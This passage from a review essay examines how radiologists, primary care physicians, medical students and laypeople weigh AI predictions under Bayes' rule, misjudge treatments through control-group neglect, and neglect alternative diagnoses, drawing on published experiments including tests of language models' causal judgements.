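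The weight of 0.26 applies to the likelihood ratio the AI would have if its evidence were independent of the radiologists' own. Full weight on that ratio would have been too much, so 0.26 doesn't mean that radiologists trusted the AI a quarter as much as they should have. Some of the discount may be a crude allowance for the overlap in evidence. When Agarwal and colleagues used the correct likelihood ratio, the estimated weight was 0.53, although that version fitted worse. Distrust also seems an unlikely explanation, since only 16% of participants said in a closing survey that the AI was inaccurate.

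The proof that automation neglect is harmless also assumes that radiologists give their own odds a weight of exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues consider 0.88 close enough, but their general result is that any weight other than 1 can do harm in some cases.

They conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. This conclusion is based on how these radiologists used this algorithm after a short introduction with 50 examples. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI.

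### The same accuracy under two labels

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) compared an AI with an ordinary test of the same accuracy, which the experiments on computer-aided detection did not do. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians, from 21.5% of the country's clinics, to assess six fictitious women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each woman, the physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and gave a new estimate. For 193 physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of white blood cells in urine. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records and a dipstick. Both groups read that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

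Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after seeing the dipstick result and by about 11 points, or 41% less, after seeing the AI's prediction. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly reacted. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Physicians who expressed scepticism about the AI, or complained that they couldn't see how it worked, were more likely to ignore it. Those who mentioned that it had more data than they did were more likely to use it. Ignoring the AI was not related to age, sex or the quality of a clinic's antibiotic prescribing.

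The AI tool may have given physicians less new information than an equally accurate dipstick, because it used patients' records and the physicians had already read each patient's age, other illnesses and prescriptions. If the AI's result partly repeated those facts, a smaller change in the physicians' estimates would also be correct under Bayes' rule. The case descriptions contained very little history, so this overlap probably explains only a small part of the gap.

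### Positive and negative results

A test with these error rates is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. A positive result occurs in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected patients, a likelihood ratio of 2. A negative result occurs in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected patients, a ratio of 1/3. If a physician initially puts the probability of infection at 50%, a positive result should raise it by 17 points, to 67%, and a negative result should lower it by 25 points, to 25%.

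Huang and colleagues estimated separate weights for positive and negative results. The table shows the answers those weights would give for an average physician who starts at 50%.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| AI tool, all physicians | 65% | 35% |
| AI tool, without those who ignored it | 71% | 30% |

Physicians came very close to Bayes' rule when they used the dipstick. With the AI, they changed their estimates by 15 points in either direction, as if both results were equally informative. When the physicians who ignored the AI are left out, the changes are larger but still symmetrical.

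Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast to training. Physicians learn that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out, and they learn this specifically for the dipstick. They have no such rule for a new AI tool, and they did not work one out from its sensitivity and specificity. If this is right, physicians in the dipstick group relied more on a well-taught habit than on a general skill with probabilities, and physicians would need to learn a similar habit for each new AI tool.

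The error also affected treatment, though the evidence is weaker. Physicians prescribed antibiotics 31% more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = 0.09). The effect was clearer among patients for whom the physician had intended to prescribe before seeing the test. Physicians changed their minds in 40% of these cases after a negative dipstick, and about 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI result (p = 0.037). Prescribing did not differ significantly between the two tests after positive results.

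### The weight on what physicians already believed

Both experiments also estimated how much weight physicians gave to their own earlier probability, which is a measure of base-rate neglect. The weight was 0.88 for the radiologists, and for the Danish physicians it was 0.82 with the dipstick and 0.87 with the AI. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, and the answers to the engineer-lawyer problem correspond to about 0.12, so these physicians mostly took their earlier probability into account.

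Physicians gave their priors slightly more weight with the AI than with the dipstick, but the difference could easily be chance. This is fairly direct evidence that the AI label did not make them neglect their priors more.

However, the prior here was the physician's own estimate for the patient, based on symptoms or an X-ray. Neither experiment gave physicians a prevalence. People may well hold on to an opinion they have just stated and still neglect a population statistic.

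### Evidence that the AI has already used

In the second part of their experiment, Huang and colleagues tested for correlation neglect, a common form of signal dependence neglect. The same physicians saw three more patients, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. About half read that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and saw a reminder on every decision screen. The others read that it had not.

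Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, and the dipstick has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%. If the two tests are independent, two positive results should raise a physician's estimate of the probability of disease from 50% to 74%. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick result, that result adds nothing, and the estimate should rise only to 67%.

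Physicians moved their estimates by about 21 points whether or not the results overlapped. Under Bayes' rule, they should have moved them 7.3 points less when the results overlapped, but the data rule out a reduction of more than about 3 points. The result did not depend on the physicians who had ignored the AI earlier or on the minority who thought they could interpret a dipstick better than the AI.

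Huang and colleagues conclude that physicians treated the two results as independent, but their estimates fit about as well with physicians discounting every pair of results out of caution. For a physician who starts at 50%, the estimated weights imply about 76% after two overlapping positive results and 75% after two independent ones. The correct answers average roughly 71% and 81%, so physicians went a little too far when the results overlapped and not far enough when they were independent. After two negative results, they moved too little in both cases. They clearly failed to respond to what they read about the overlap, which is consistent with both explanations.

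The prescriptions are better evidence of double counting. In the first part, physicians judged some patients with mild symptoms from the AI's result alone. Later they judged patients with the same symptoms from an equally accurate AI result and the redundant dipstick. They prescribed antibiotics in 8% of cases after a positive AI result alone, and about twice as often when the redundant dipstick was also positive. This comparison is based on only 130 decisions by 80 physicians.

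More than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to them to see the dipstick result separately. This is reasonable because seeing the result lets them check one of the AI's inputs, but they may also count that input twice. Users could make a similar mistake when a chatbot gives a diagnosis and then lists their symptoms as its reasons.

### Students who gave an AI too much weight

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error. Its participants were 257 medical students in China, in their fourth to sixth year, though the paper often calls them "physicians". Each answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs a patient should get. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, while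 the students had scored 62% on similar questions without it.

For each change of belief, Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI would have to be for the change to follow Bayes' rule.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without an explanation | 84% | 76% |
| Advice with an explanation | 88% | 79% |

The paper's main claim is that students treated an AI that explained its advice as 15 percentage points more accurate than it was. That figure comes from a situation in which they updated as if the AI were 88% accurate. Students who saw only the advice updated as if it were 84% accurate in the same situation, so explanations don't account for most of the excess.

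This measure is very sensitive to rounding. A student who already gives 90% to the drug the AI recommends should move to 99%. If she enters 100% instead, the formula gives an implied AI accuracy of 100%. The paper's worked example is also wrong. It gives an implied accuracy of about 85% for a student who moves from 30% to 85%, but the formula gives 77%.

The benchmark also treats the recommendation as the only evidence. If an explanation reminds a student of something she knows or gives her a fact to check, a larger change is reasonable. This could account for some of the excess when the AI was right. It does little to justify the 79% when the AI was wrong, because a student who checked the reasoning should have become more doubtful.

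When the AI was wrong, explanations made students' final answers worse. Students gave the correct drug an average probability of 14% without an explanation and 9% with one. Among students whose first choice had been correct, the averages were 36% and 21%. When the AI was right, explanations raised the average probability of the correct drug from 87% to 94%. Explanations still helped by 3.3 points on balance, because the AI was right often enough.

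Khanna and colleagues also varied the format. Some students saw a single drug, and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was right and gave no explanation, the implied accuracy was 90% for a single drug and 78% for the probabilities. When it was wrong, the implied accuracy was 72% for the probabilities alone, which is about correct, but adding an explanation raised it to 80%. The probabilities also name a second drug, although Khanna and colleagues assume that both formats carry the same information. A student who takes the 30% seriously will put less weight on the first choice, so some of the apparent caution may come from reading the prediction carefully.

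### Underweighting an AI and still following its mistakes

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) also estimated this weight, but for laypeople. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, they showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then gave a verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants 61%. In a version of Grether's formula, participants gave the AI's verdict a weight of 0.51 and their own first estimate a weight of 0.78.

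The table lists the estimates. The figures for medical students are rough conversions from their average implied accuracy, and rounding to 100% may have inflated them.

| Experiment | Participants | AI output | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists | Probability | 0.26 |
| Huang and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Positive verdict | 0.87 |
| | | Negative verdict | 0.55 |
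| Kovach and colleagues | Laypeople | Verdict | 0.51 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Advice without explanation | about 1.2 |
| | | Advice with explanation | about 1.3 |

These experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show why people gave the AI more weight in some than in others. The format of the output can't fully explain the differences, because people underweighted both verdicts and probabilities. Nor can the AI's explanations, because the students overweighted its advice without them. The students may have deferred more because they were less experienced, or because seeing a drug's name jogged their memory. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, and they suggest that people give more weight to a single recommendation than to probabilities, somewhat more to a recommendation with an explanation than to one without, and less to a new AI tool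 than to a familiar test.

A low weight is also compatible with a good deal of over-reliance, because over-reliance concerns final choices when the AI is wrong, while the weights describe changes of belief in all cases. Suppose a doctor thinks a healthy patient has a 40% chance of being ill, and she treats anyone above 50%. The AI wrongly predicts illness, and its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to 67%. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight, her estimate rises to 54%, so she still treats the patient. An experimenter who records only her decision will count it as over-reliance, even though she underweighted the AI.

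An average weight can also obscure differences between physicians. The Danish physicians gave a positive AI result an average weight of 0.87, but a third of them largely ignored the AI, and the rest gave positive results a weight of 1.26, which is slightly too high. A hospital with such a staff would have some doctors who dismiss correct warnings and others who follow false ones too readily. Telling all of them to trust the AI more, or less, would help one group and harm the other.

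The same person may also underweight some advice and overweight the rest. Kovach and colleagues found that people barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with a confident belief, and changed them most when it contradicted one. The averages closely fit a rule in which people keep their estimate if the AI agrees and move it 56% of the way to 50% if it disagrees. The table applies this rule to a verdict of "over 21". The correct answers assume that the AI is equally accurate for both age groups and that its errors are unrelated to the participant's.

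| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Correct answer after "over 21" | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 40% | 68% | 46% |
| 80% | 93% | 80% |

Someone who follows this rule learns too little from an AI that agrees with her and gives up too much when it contradicts a belief she had good reason to hold. Grether's formula with a single weight can't represent this, and it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in the average answers, compared with 91% for the rule. But the formula best described roughly a third of the individual participants, so not everyone follows the rule. The pattern was the same whether or not participants had read how accurate the AI was.

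Most of these estimates come from people's first encounter with a tool, and the weight they give it may change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and the rejection rate can't show which. Individual radiologists still ranged from rejecting half of its positive findings to accepting nearly all of them. On average, physicians who have used an AI for years may give it considerably more weight than the Danish physicians gave to a tool they had only read about.

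## Control-group neglect in judging a recommended treatment

Even physicians who have used an AI for years and seen what happened to their patients can find it hard to judge its advice to give a drug, because they also need to know how untreated patients fare.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose 48 people have the same disease, and 36 of them take a drug for it.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
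| Took the drug | 27 (a) | 9 (b) |
| Did not take the drug | 9 (c) | 3 (d) |

The contingency, written ΔP, is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it:

$$\Delta P = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Of the 36 patients who took the drug, 27 recovered, and of the 12 who didn't take it, 9 recovered. Both rates are 75%, so the drug has no effect. But more than half of all the patients took it and recovered, so it looks like a success to someone who doesn't work out the two rates.

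*Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) used these numbers to study how people judge a useless drug. It cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Perales and Shanks, which found that a rule weighting the four numbers unequally fits people's judgements best. Treated patients who recovered (a) get the most weight, followed by treated patients who didn't (b), untreated patients who recovered (c), and untreated patients who didn't (d). People therefore pay some attention to the control group, but less than ΔP requires.

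The "illusion of causality" is the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. The illusion gets stronger when more people take the treatment and when more people recover, because both increase the number of treated patients who recover. If 75% of 48 patients take a useless drug and 75% recover, 27 patients will take it and recover. If both shares are 50%, only 12 will. In both cases the recovery rate is the same with and without the drug, so ΔP is zero. Unproven remedies for headaches and back pain meet both conditions. The pain usually goes away by itself, and people take the remedies freely because they seem to have no side effects.

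### More patients did not cure the illusion

Barberia and colleagues showed 150 psychology students the records of patients with an invented disease, one at a time. The students predicted whether each patient would recover and then saw the outcome. They rated the drug from 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (totally effective). One group gave its first rating after 48 patients, and the other after 288 patients in the same proportions.

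The correct rating was 0, but the students who had seen 288 patients gave an average of 55, about the same as those who had seen 48. This is a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner model, an influential theory of learning in which each treated recovery strengthens a mental link between drug and recovery, and each treated failure weakens it. With these numbers, the model predicts a strong initial illusion that fades to nothing as people see more patients.

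The students also estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover. After 288 patients, their average estimates were 72 with the drug and 58 without it. They underestimated recovery without the drug, which was 75%. But even by their own estimates, the drug helps only 14 patients in 100, far below a rating of 55. A false belief about the control group therefore can't explain most of the rating. Either the students didn't subtract one rate from the other, or they took "effective" to mean something else, such as how often treated patients get better.

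Other evidence suggests that the wording matters. *The more, the merrier* (Barberia, Blanco and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2020) cites an experiment in which the illusion was smaller when people judged whether a medicine "causes" the healings than when they judged whether it is "effective". Ratings of effectiveness probably exaggerate the illusion, but the 14 points are still an error because the drug did nothing.

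The illusion also occurs outside rapid laboratory tasks. Rottman (2025), in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, describes an earlier experiment in which people who received one observation a day on their phones for several weeks also came to believe in a connection that did not exist.

### Physicians and an AI's treatment labels

Vinas and colleagues gave practising physicians a similar task and added an AI. They recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the answers of 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The first group had been working for 13 years on average and the second for 11, and general medicine was the most common specialty in both.

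Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients and could give them a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly labeled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned whether the patient recovered.

The labels were wrong in both experiments. In one, the drug worked equally well for all patients, raising the recovery rate from 20% to 70%. In the other, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each class of patient.

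| Drug | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating (ΔP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The ratings for high-sensitivity patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians who ignored untreated patients altogether would give ratings near 70. Recovery without the drug was 50 percentage points higher in the useless-drug experiment, so the rating should have been 50 points lower, but it fell by only about 2.

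This comparison uses separate samples of physicians, and Vinas and colleagues did not randomly assign them to the two experiments. But they recruited both samples in the same way, and the ratings vary little enough that a true difference of more than about 6 points would be surprising. Only a very large difference between the samples could hide a 50-point effect.

The ratings of the effective drug are weaker evidence of error than those of the useless one, because ΔP is not the only reasonable measure of effectiveness. In the 1990s the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed "causal power", which is the share of patients the drug cures among those who would not have recovered without it. For the effective drug, 80% of patients would not have recovered untreated and the drug cures 50% of all patients, so its causal power is 50/80, or 62.5%. By this measure, the rating of 69.5 is only 7 points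 too high, and the rating for low-sensitivity patients is too low. The useless drug scores zero on both measures, so its rating of 67.6 is far too high by either one.

A physician who took the question to be about how often treated patients recover would correctly answer 70 in both experiments. Barberia and colleagues asked for separate recovery rates with and without the drug, but Vinas and colleagues did not, so it is hard to tell how many physicians read the question this way. But that reading can't explain the ratings of about 50 for low-sensitivity patients, because treated patients in that class also recovered 70% of the time.

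The physicians may have given these lower ratings because they believed the label, or because they were influenced by the number of successes they saw. In the useless-drug experiment, the average physician saw about 16 treated recoveries among high-sensitivity patients and 8 among low-sensitivity ones, only because of how many patients of each kind they treated. Physicians who gave the drug to more low-sensitivity patients also tended to rate it as more effective for those patients (correlations of 0.40 with the effective drug and 0.57 with the useless one). This fits the second explanation, but physicians who already thought the drug worked for these patients would also have prescribed it more. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the correlations which came first.

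### Ignoring untreated patients and not having any

A person can misjudge a treatment by ignoring control-group data or by never collecting them. These errors need different remedies but are easy to confuse when the same person judges the drug and decides who gets it. The table shows what the average physician in the useless-drug experiment would have seen, given how many patients of each class the physicians treated.

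| AI's label | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Low sensitivity | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

The physicians' estimate for high-sensitivity patients was bound to be uncertain because they had only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. In the effective-drug experiment, they had about three untreated high-sensitivity patients on average. Some physicians probably treated all 30 and had no comparison within that class.

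However, lack of data can't be the main reason physicians believed in the useless drug. They had plenty of control data for low-sensitivity patients, with 19 untreated and 11 treated patients who recovered at the same rate, and they still gave an average rating of 47. The untreated low-sensitivity patients were also informative about the other class, because the AI's label described how well a patient would respond to the drug and gave no reason to think that the two classes would differ without the drug. A physician who pooled all 60 patients would have found a difference in recovery of about zero between treated and untreated patients, with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, yet the average rating across both classes was 57.

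The physicians would have found it harder to discover that the labels were wrong. In the effective-drug experiment, the average physician treated about 27 high-sensitivity patients and 17 low-sensitivity ones. The recovery rates of two groups this small can easily differ by 25 points by chance, so finding similar rates doesn't rule out a real difference of that size. The physicians' ratings for the two classes differed by 18.5 points, which was not unreasonable if they started with some trust in the AI. Vinas and colleagues count both belief in the labels and belief in the useless drug as mistakes, but believing in the useless drug is a much clearer mistake.

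Physicians also have a good reason not to collect control data, because untreated patients may suffer. If the physicians had given the effective drug to all 60 patients, about 42 would have recovered. Instead, about 34 did, and roughly four fifths of the missed recoveries were among patients with the low-sensitivity label. Withholding the useless drug did not reduce recoveries. A physician still trying to find out whether a drug works can't know which situation applies.

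People do not seem to become more cautious when they have no control data. In one experiment, Barberia, Blanco and Rodríguez-Ferreiro told 40 students about patients who had taken one of two herbal infusions for a headache. Thirty-six had taken one infusion and 12 the other, and 75% of each group recovered. There were no untreated patients, so the students could not know whether either infusion worked. They still rated the common one at 67 and the rare one at 58, at least as high as ratings in earlier experiments that included untreated patients. Twenty-seven of the 40 said they would choose the common infusion for their own headache.

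Control-group neglect could matter for AI advice even when the AI's recommendations aren't based on which treatment is better. If a tool recommends one of two equally good drugs three times as often, perhaps because it comes first in a list, its users will see three times as many recoveries with that drug. They may conclude that the drug is better and that the tool was right to recommend it more often.

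### Untreated patients who are not comparable

Control-group data can also mislead people who do use them, if the treated and untreated patients differed to begin with. Vinas and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every patient the same chance of recovery. In practice, an AI may base its recommendations on how ill people are, and if people follow its advice, the treated and untreated groups will differ in how ill they were before treatment.

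Suppose an AI recommends a useless drug mainly for mild cases. Of 100 patients with mild cases, 90% recover with or without the drug, and physicians give it to 80. Of 100 patients with severe cases, 40% recover either way, and physicians give it to 20.

| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 |
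| Severe cases | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 points |

A hospital that compared all treated patients with all untreated ones would wrongly conclude that the drug raises recovery by 30 points. It could avoid this error by calculating ΔP separately for mild and severe cases, or by using a statistical method that adjusts for many factors at once.

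People can partly adjust for a second cause without statistics. Rottman reviews experiments in which people judged one possible cause while taking another into account, and tested whether they could still do so when they saw one case a day for 24 days. They could, but they adjusted too little, whether they saw the cases daily or in quick succession. They also tended to underrate a weak cause when a stronger one was present. A physician who has learned to ask about untreated patients may therefore still be misled about a drug that an AI recommends only for patients with a good outlook.

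### How much of the effect is due to AI

Every physician in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw labels from an AI. No comparison group worked without labels or received the same labels from a colleague or a clinical guideline. The experiments therefore can't show that the AI caused physicians to neglect untreated patients, or that its labels influenced them more than labels from another source would have.

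The effect may not require an AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, ran almost the same task with laypeople but did not attribute the classification to an AI. They tested 99 internet users with the effective drug and 170 psychology students with the useless one. Both groups rated the drug as more effective for patients classified as sensitive, and the students believed that the useless drug worked.

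The 2025 experiments also help separate the effect of believing the label from the effect of seeing more successes. Vinas and colleagues randomly gave participants a tight or an ample budget for the drug, though even the tight one was enough to treat everyone. With an ample budget, the internet users gave the effective drug to both classes about equally often. They still rated it as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, so the label influenced their ratings even when they had similar experience with both classes.

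When their budget was tight, people gave fewer doses of the drug to patients with the unfavourable label and rated it as less effective for them. A statistical analysis suggested that the fewer doses explained the lower ratings. This is better evidence than the physicians' correlations because the budgets were randomly assigned, although people still chose how many doses to give. Both explanations for the gap between the classes are probably partly right.

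Vinas and colleagues suggest automation bias as one possible cause, together with a tendency to use the drug where one expects it to work. But neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they treated either class. They gave these opinions at the end of the effective-drug experiment, where they rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. Perhaps the physicians would have followed any official-looking classification. Comparing the size of the effect in physicians and laypeople would not settle this, because the two studies also differed in the participants' profession and in whether there was a budget.

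Vinas and colleagues discuss several other limitations of the physician experiments. Participants reported their own profession. The disease and drug were invented, so the physicians could not use their medical knowledge, and they had none of the history or test results that a real patient would bring. They could only choose whether to treat. They also saw the label before deciding and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues think most physicians probably assumed someone had.

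Vinas and colleagues take a more charitable interpretation seriously. Physicians learn to follow established classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, which is usually good for patients. When they know nothing about a disease, deferring to the system may be sensible. Vinas and colleagues reply that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug. This reply works well for the useless drug, since a label identifying who responds best to a drug is not evidence that the drug works, although it might lead people to assume that it does.

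The lack of real patients may make less difference than it seems. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a review of research on how people reason about causes, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) cite economics experiments in which biases persisted when researchers raised the stakes by orders of magnitude, though they sometimes became slightly weaker. Those stakes were financial, and responsibility for a patient may affect physicians differently.

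### Asking a chatbot whether a remedy worked

Someone who is unsure whether a remedy worked may ask a chatbot, which could correct or reinforce the illusion that it did. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave three language models the kind of task that psychologists give to people. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, stating whether each patient took a treatment and whether each recovered. In every list, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

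In a second paper, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) retested the same models, presenting each list ten times. The correct answer was always 0.

| Model | Average rating, 2024 | Answers of 0, 2024 | Average rating, 2025 | Answers of 0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 0% | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 12% | 41 | 4.6% |
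| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 | 28.5% | 33 | 20.5% |

The test that produced these poor results was unfair to language models. The instructions asked for a single number with no explanation, so the models could not count the patients and write out the two recovery rates. Carro and colleagues did not include any treatments that worked, so we cannot tell whether the models would have rated an effective treatment higher or were choosing a number near the middle of the scale for lack of a better basis. Both papers mention that the 0–100 scale may have pushed the answers up. The order of the patients may also have had an effect. The list in the 2025 paper's example begins with 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered.

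Some of the treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, but the models rated invented treatments at least as high. Prior knowledge of the real treatments therefore doesn't explain the results, although knowing that paracetamol reduces fever is a good reason to answer above 0 even if one list of patients shows no benefit.

All three models are also long out of date. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) used a different causal task and found that most of the language models it tested avoided errors that people tend to make, such as seeing connections between independent causes. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their answers fit a consistent causal model better. Given a complete list of patients and space to write out its reasoning, a current chatbot would probably calculate ΔP correctly, as current models do with Bayes' rule, but none of these studies tested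 this.

What a chatbot does without the list matters more. Someone who writes "I took this supplement and my cold was gone in a week, did it work?" is describing one patient in the treated-and-recovered cell. To answer usefully, the chatbot has to notice that the control group is missing and supply the recovery rate for untreated colds, most of which go away in about a week. Carro and colleagues gave the models they tested all four cells, so their results are little evidence of whether chatbots do this.

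### What might help

The simplest remedy would be for the AI to show recovery rates with and without treatment side by side for each class of patient. For example, a tool that labels someone "highly sensitive" to a drug could add that 70% of such patients recover with the drug and 70% without it. The figures would need to come from a randomised trial or another fair comparison, which many developers may not have.

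Showing people untreated patients does not always correct their ratings. In a second experiment with 96 people online, Barberia, Blanco and Rodríguez-Ferreiro again compared a common remedy with a rare one. Some participants also saw 24 untreated patients, who recovered just as often as the treated ones. These participants still rated the common remedy as more effective. But the information affected which option they said they would choose for their own headache, which is arguably more important than the rating. They saw the untreated patients one at a time, and a display that put the recovery rates with and without treatment side by side might work better.

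Asking people to estimate how many patients would recover with and without a treatment seems to help a little. In the 2019 experiment by Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, one group of students made both estimates and rated the drug after every 48 patients, until they had seen 288. Their final rating averaged 44, compared with 55 for the students who answered these questions only once, at the end. The evidence for this difference was modest, and 44 is still a high rating for a useless drug. It is also unclear whether the estimates or the repeated ratings helped. Still, an AI tool could easily ask its users how many patients they would expect to recover without the treatment.

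These remedies don't help physicians who have hardly any untreated patients to learn from. They would have to withhold the drug from some people, which is ethical only when there is real doubt about whether it works. Vinas and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which a limited budget led participants to give a useless drug to fewer patients. These participants saw more people recover without the drug and had a weaker illusion that it worked.

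Once there were labels, however, the tight budget made people withhold the drug mainly from patients with the unfavourable label. This widened the gap between their ratings of the two classes, even though the classes were really the same. Physicians who use an AI's advice to decide whom to leave untreated could have the same problem. To test the advice, they would have to choose the untreated patients at random within each class, as in a clinical trial.

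None of these experiments tested a remedy on people who were following an AI's advice. Vinas and colleagues suspect that physicians would have paid more attention to the outcomes if the AI had carried a label such as "experimental", and they suggest studying the effect of having physicians give their own opinion before they see the AI's. Both would be easy to add to their task, but neither would give physicians more control-group data. A physician who distrusts the AI's labels may still believe a useless drug works because most of the patients who took it got better.

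## Neglect of alternative diagnoses

People who judge a drug only by the patients who took it overlook those who would have recovered without it. People make a similar mistake in diagnosis when they check how well one disease explains a symptom but not how well other diseases would.

Suppose an AI names disease A as the diagnosis, explaining that 90% of patients with A have the user's symptom. The only other candidate is disease B, which is equally common. How strongly the explanation supports A depends on the share of patients with B who have the symptom, which the AI did not provide.

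| Patients with B who have the symptom | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |

The symptom is equally typical of A in every row, but in the last row it is not evidence for A. A user can also overlook a disease completely. If 30% of patients with B have the symptom, A looks 75% likely to a user who considers only A and B. But if a third disease, C, is equally common and 90% of its patients have the symptom, the probability of A is only 43%.

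### The percentage people do not look up

*The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) defines pseudodiagnosticity as a strong tendency to select and use worthless information when equally available information would help to decide between hypotheses. The term comes from a 1979 experiment by Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo, in which people had two hypotheses and two pieces of evidence, and could look up two of the four relevant percentages. To learn anything useful, they had to look up the same piece of evidence under both hypotheses, but the overwhelming majority drew conclusions without doing so.

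In the 1981 version, 167 students imagined finding a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle, from either Coral Island or Shell Island. On Coral Island, 61% of pots had wide mouths and 52% had curved handles. A student who looked up only these two figures would probably choose Coral Island. But both features were more common on Shell Island, at 66% and 58%, so both were evidence for Shell Island. On the first of four problems, fewer than a quarter of students looked up the figures for the same feature on both islands, which they needed to make a useful comparison.

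Practice alone helped only a little, partly because a bad method often gives the right answer. By the fourth problem, 33% of the control group chose a useful pair. All 41 control students who had chosen badly on the third problem but happened to name the right island chose badly again. After each answer, a second group had to uncover one more percentage that completed a useful pair, and 71% of this group chose well by the end. Students changed their method most often when they saw the missing figure after getting the answer wrong. People who use an accurate AI may rarely have this experience, since its diagnosis will usually be right whether or not they considered alternatives.

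Medical training doesn't seem to prevent the error. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a test of 65 medical students who had finished their coursework. A patient with a fever and a rash had one of two equally common fictitious diseases, Type A or Type B. The students saw that 84% of Type A patients have a rash, and could uncover one of three other percentages. They needed the share of Type B patients with a rash. Only 11 of the 65 chose it on both of two problems, and about seven would have done so by choosing at random.

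Calling the other choices "worthless" is a little too strong. A student who assumes that a typical symptom affects about half of the patients with any disease would learn something from a high rate of fever in Type A. But the student would be guessing the rate of fever in the other disease, which they could have found under a sticker.

People do much better when they can see both percentages. In an experiment by Skov and Sherman, people had to find out whether an invisible creature was a "Glom" or a "Fizo". They were shown how common each feature was in both groups, for example that 90% of Gloms gurgle a lot but only 50% of Fizos do, and they mostly asked about the features that best separated the two. A later experiment randomly assigned people either to this kind of task or to one where they had to seek the percentages themselves, and found the same difference. People therefore seem able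 to recognise useful evidence when they see both percentages, but often fail to seek the missing one. An AI that reports only how many patients with A have the symptom leaves its users to seek the other percentage themselves.

### When people do think of other causes

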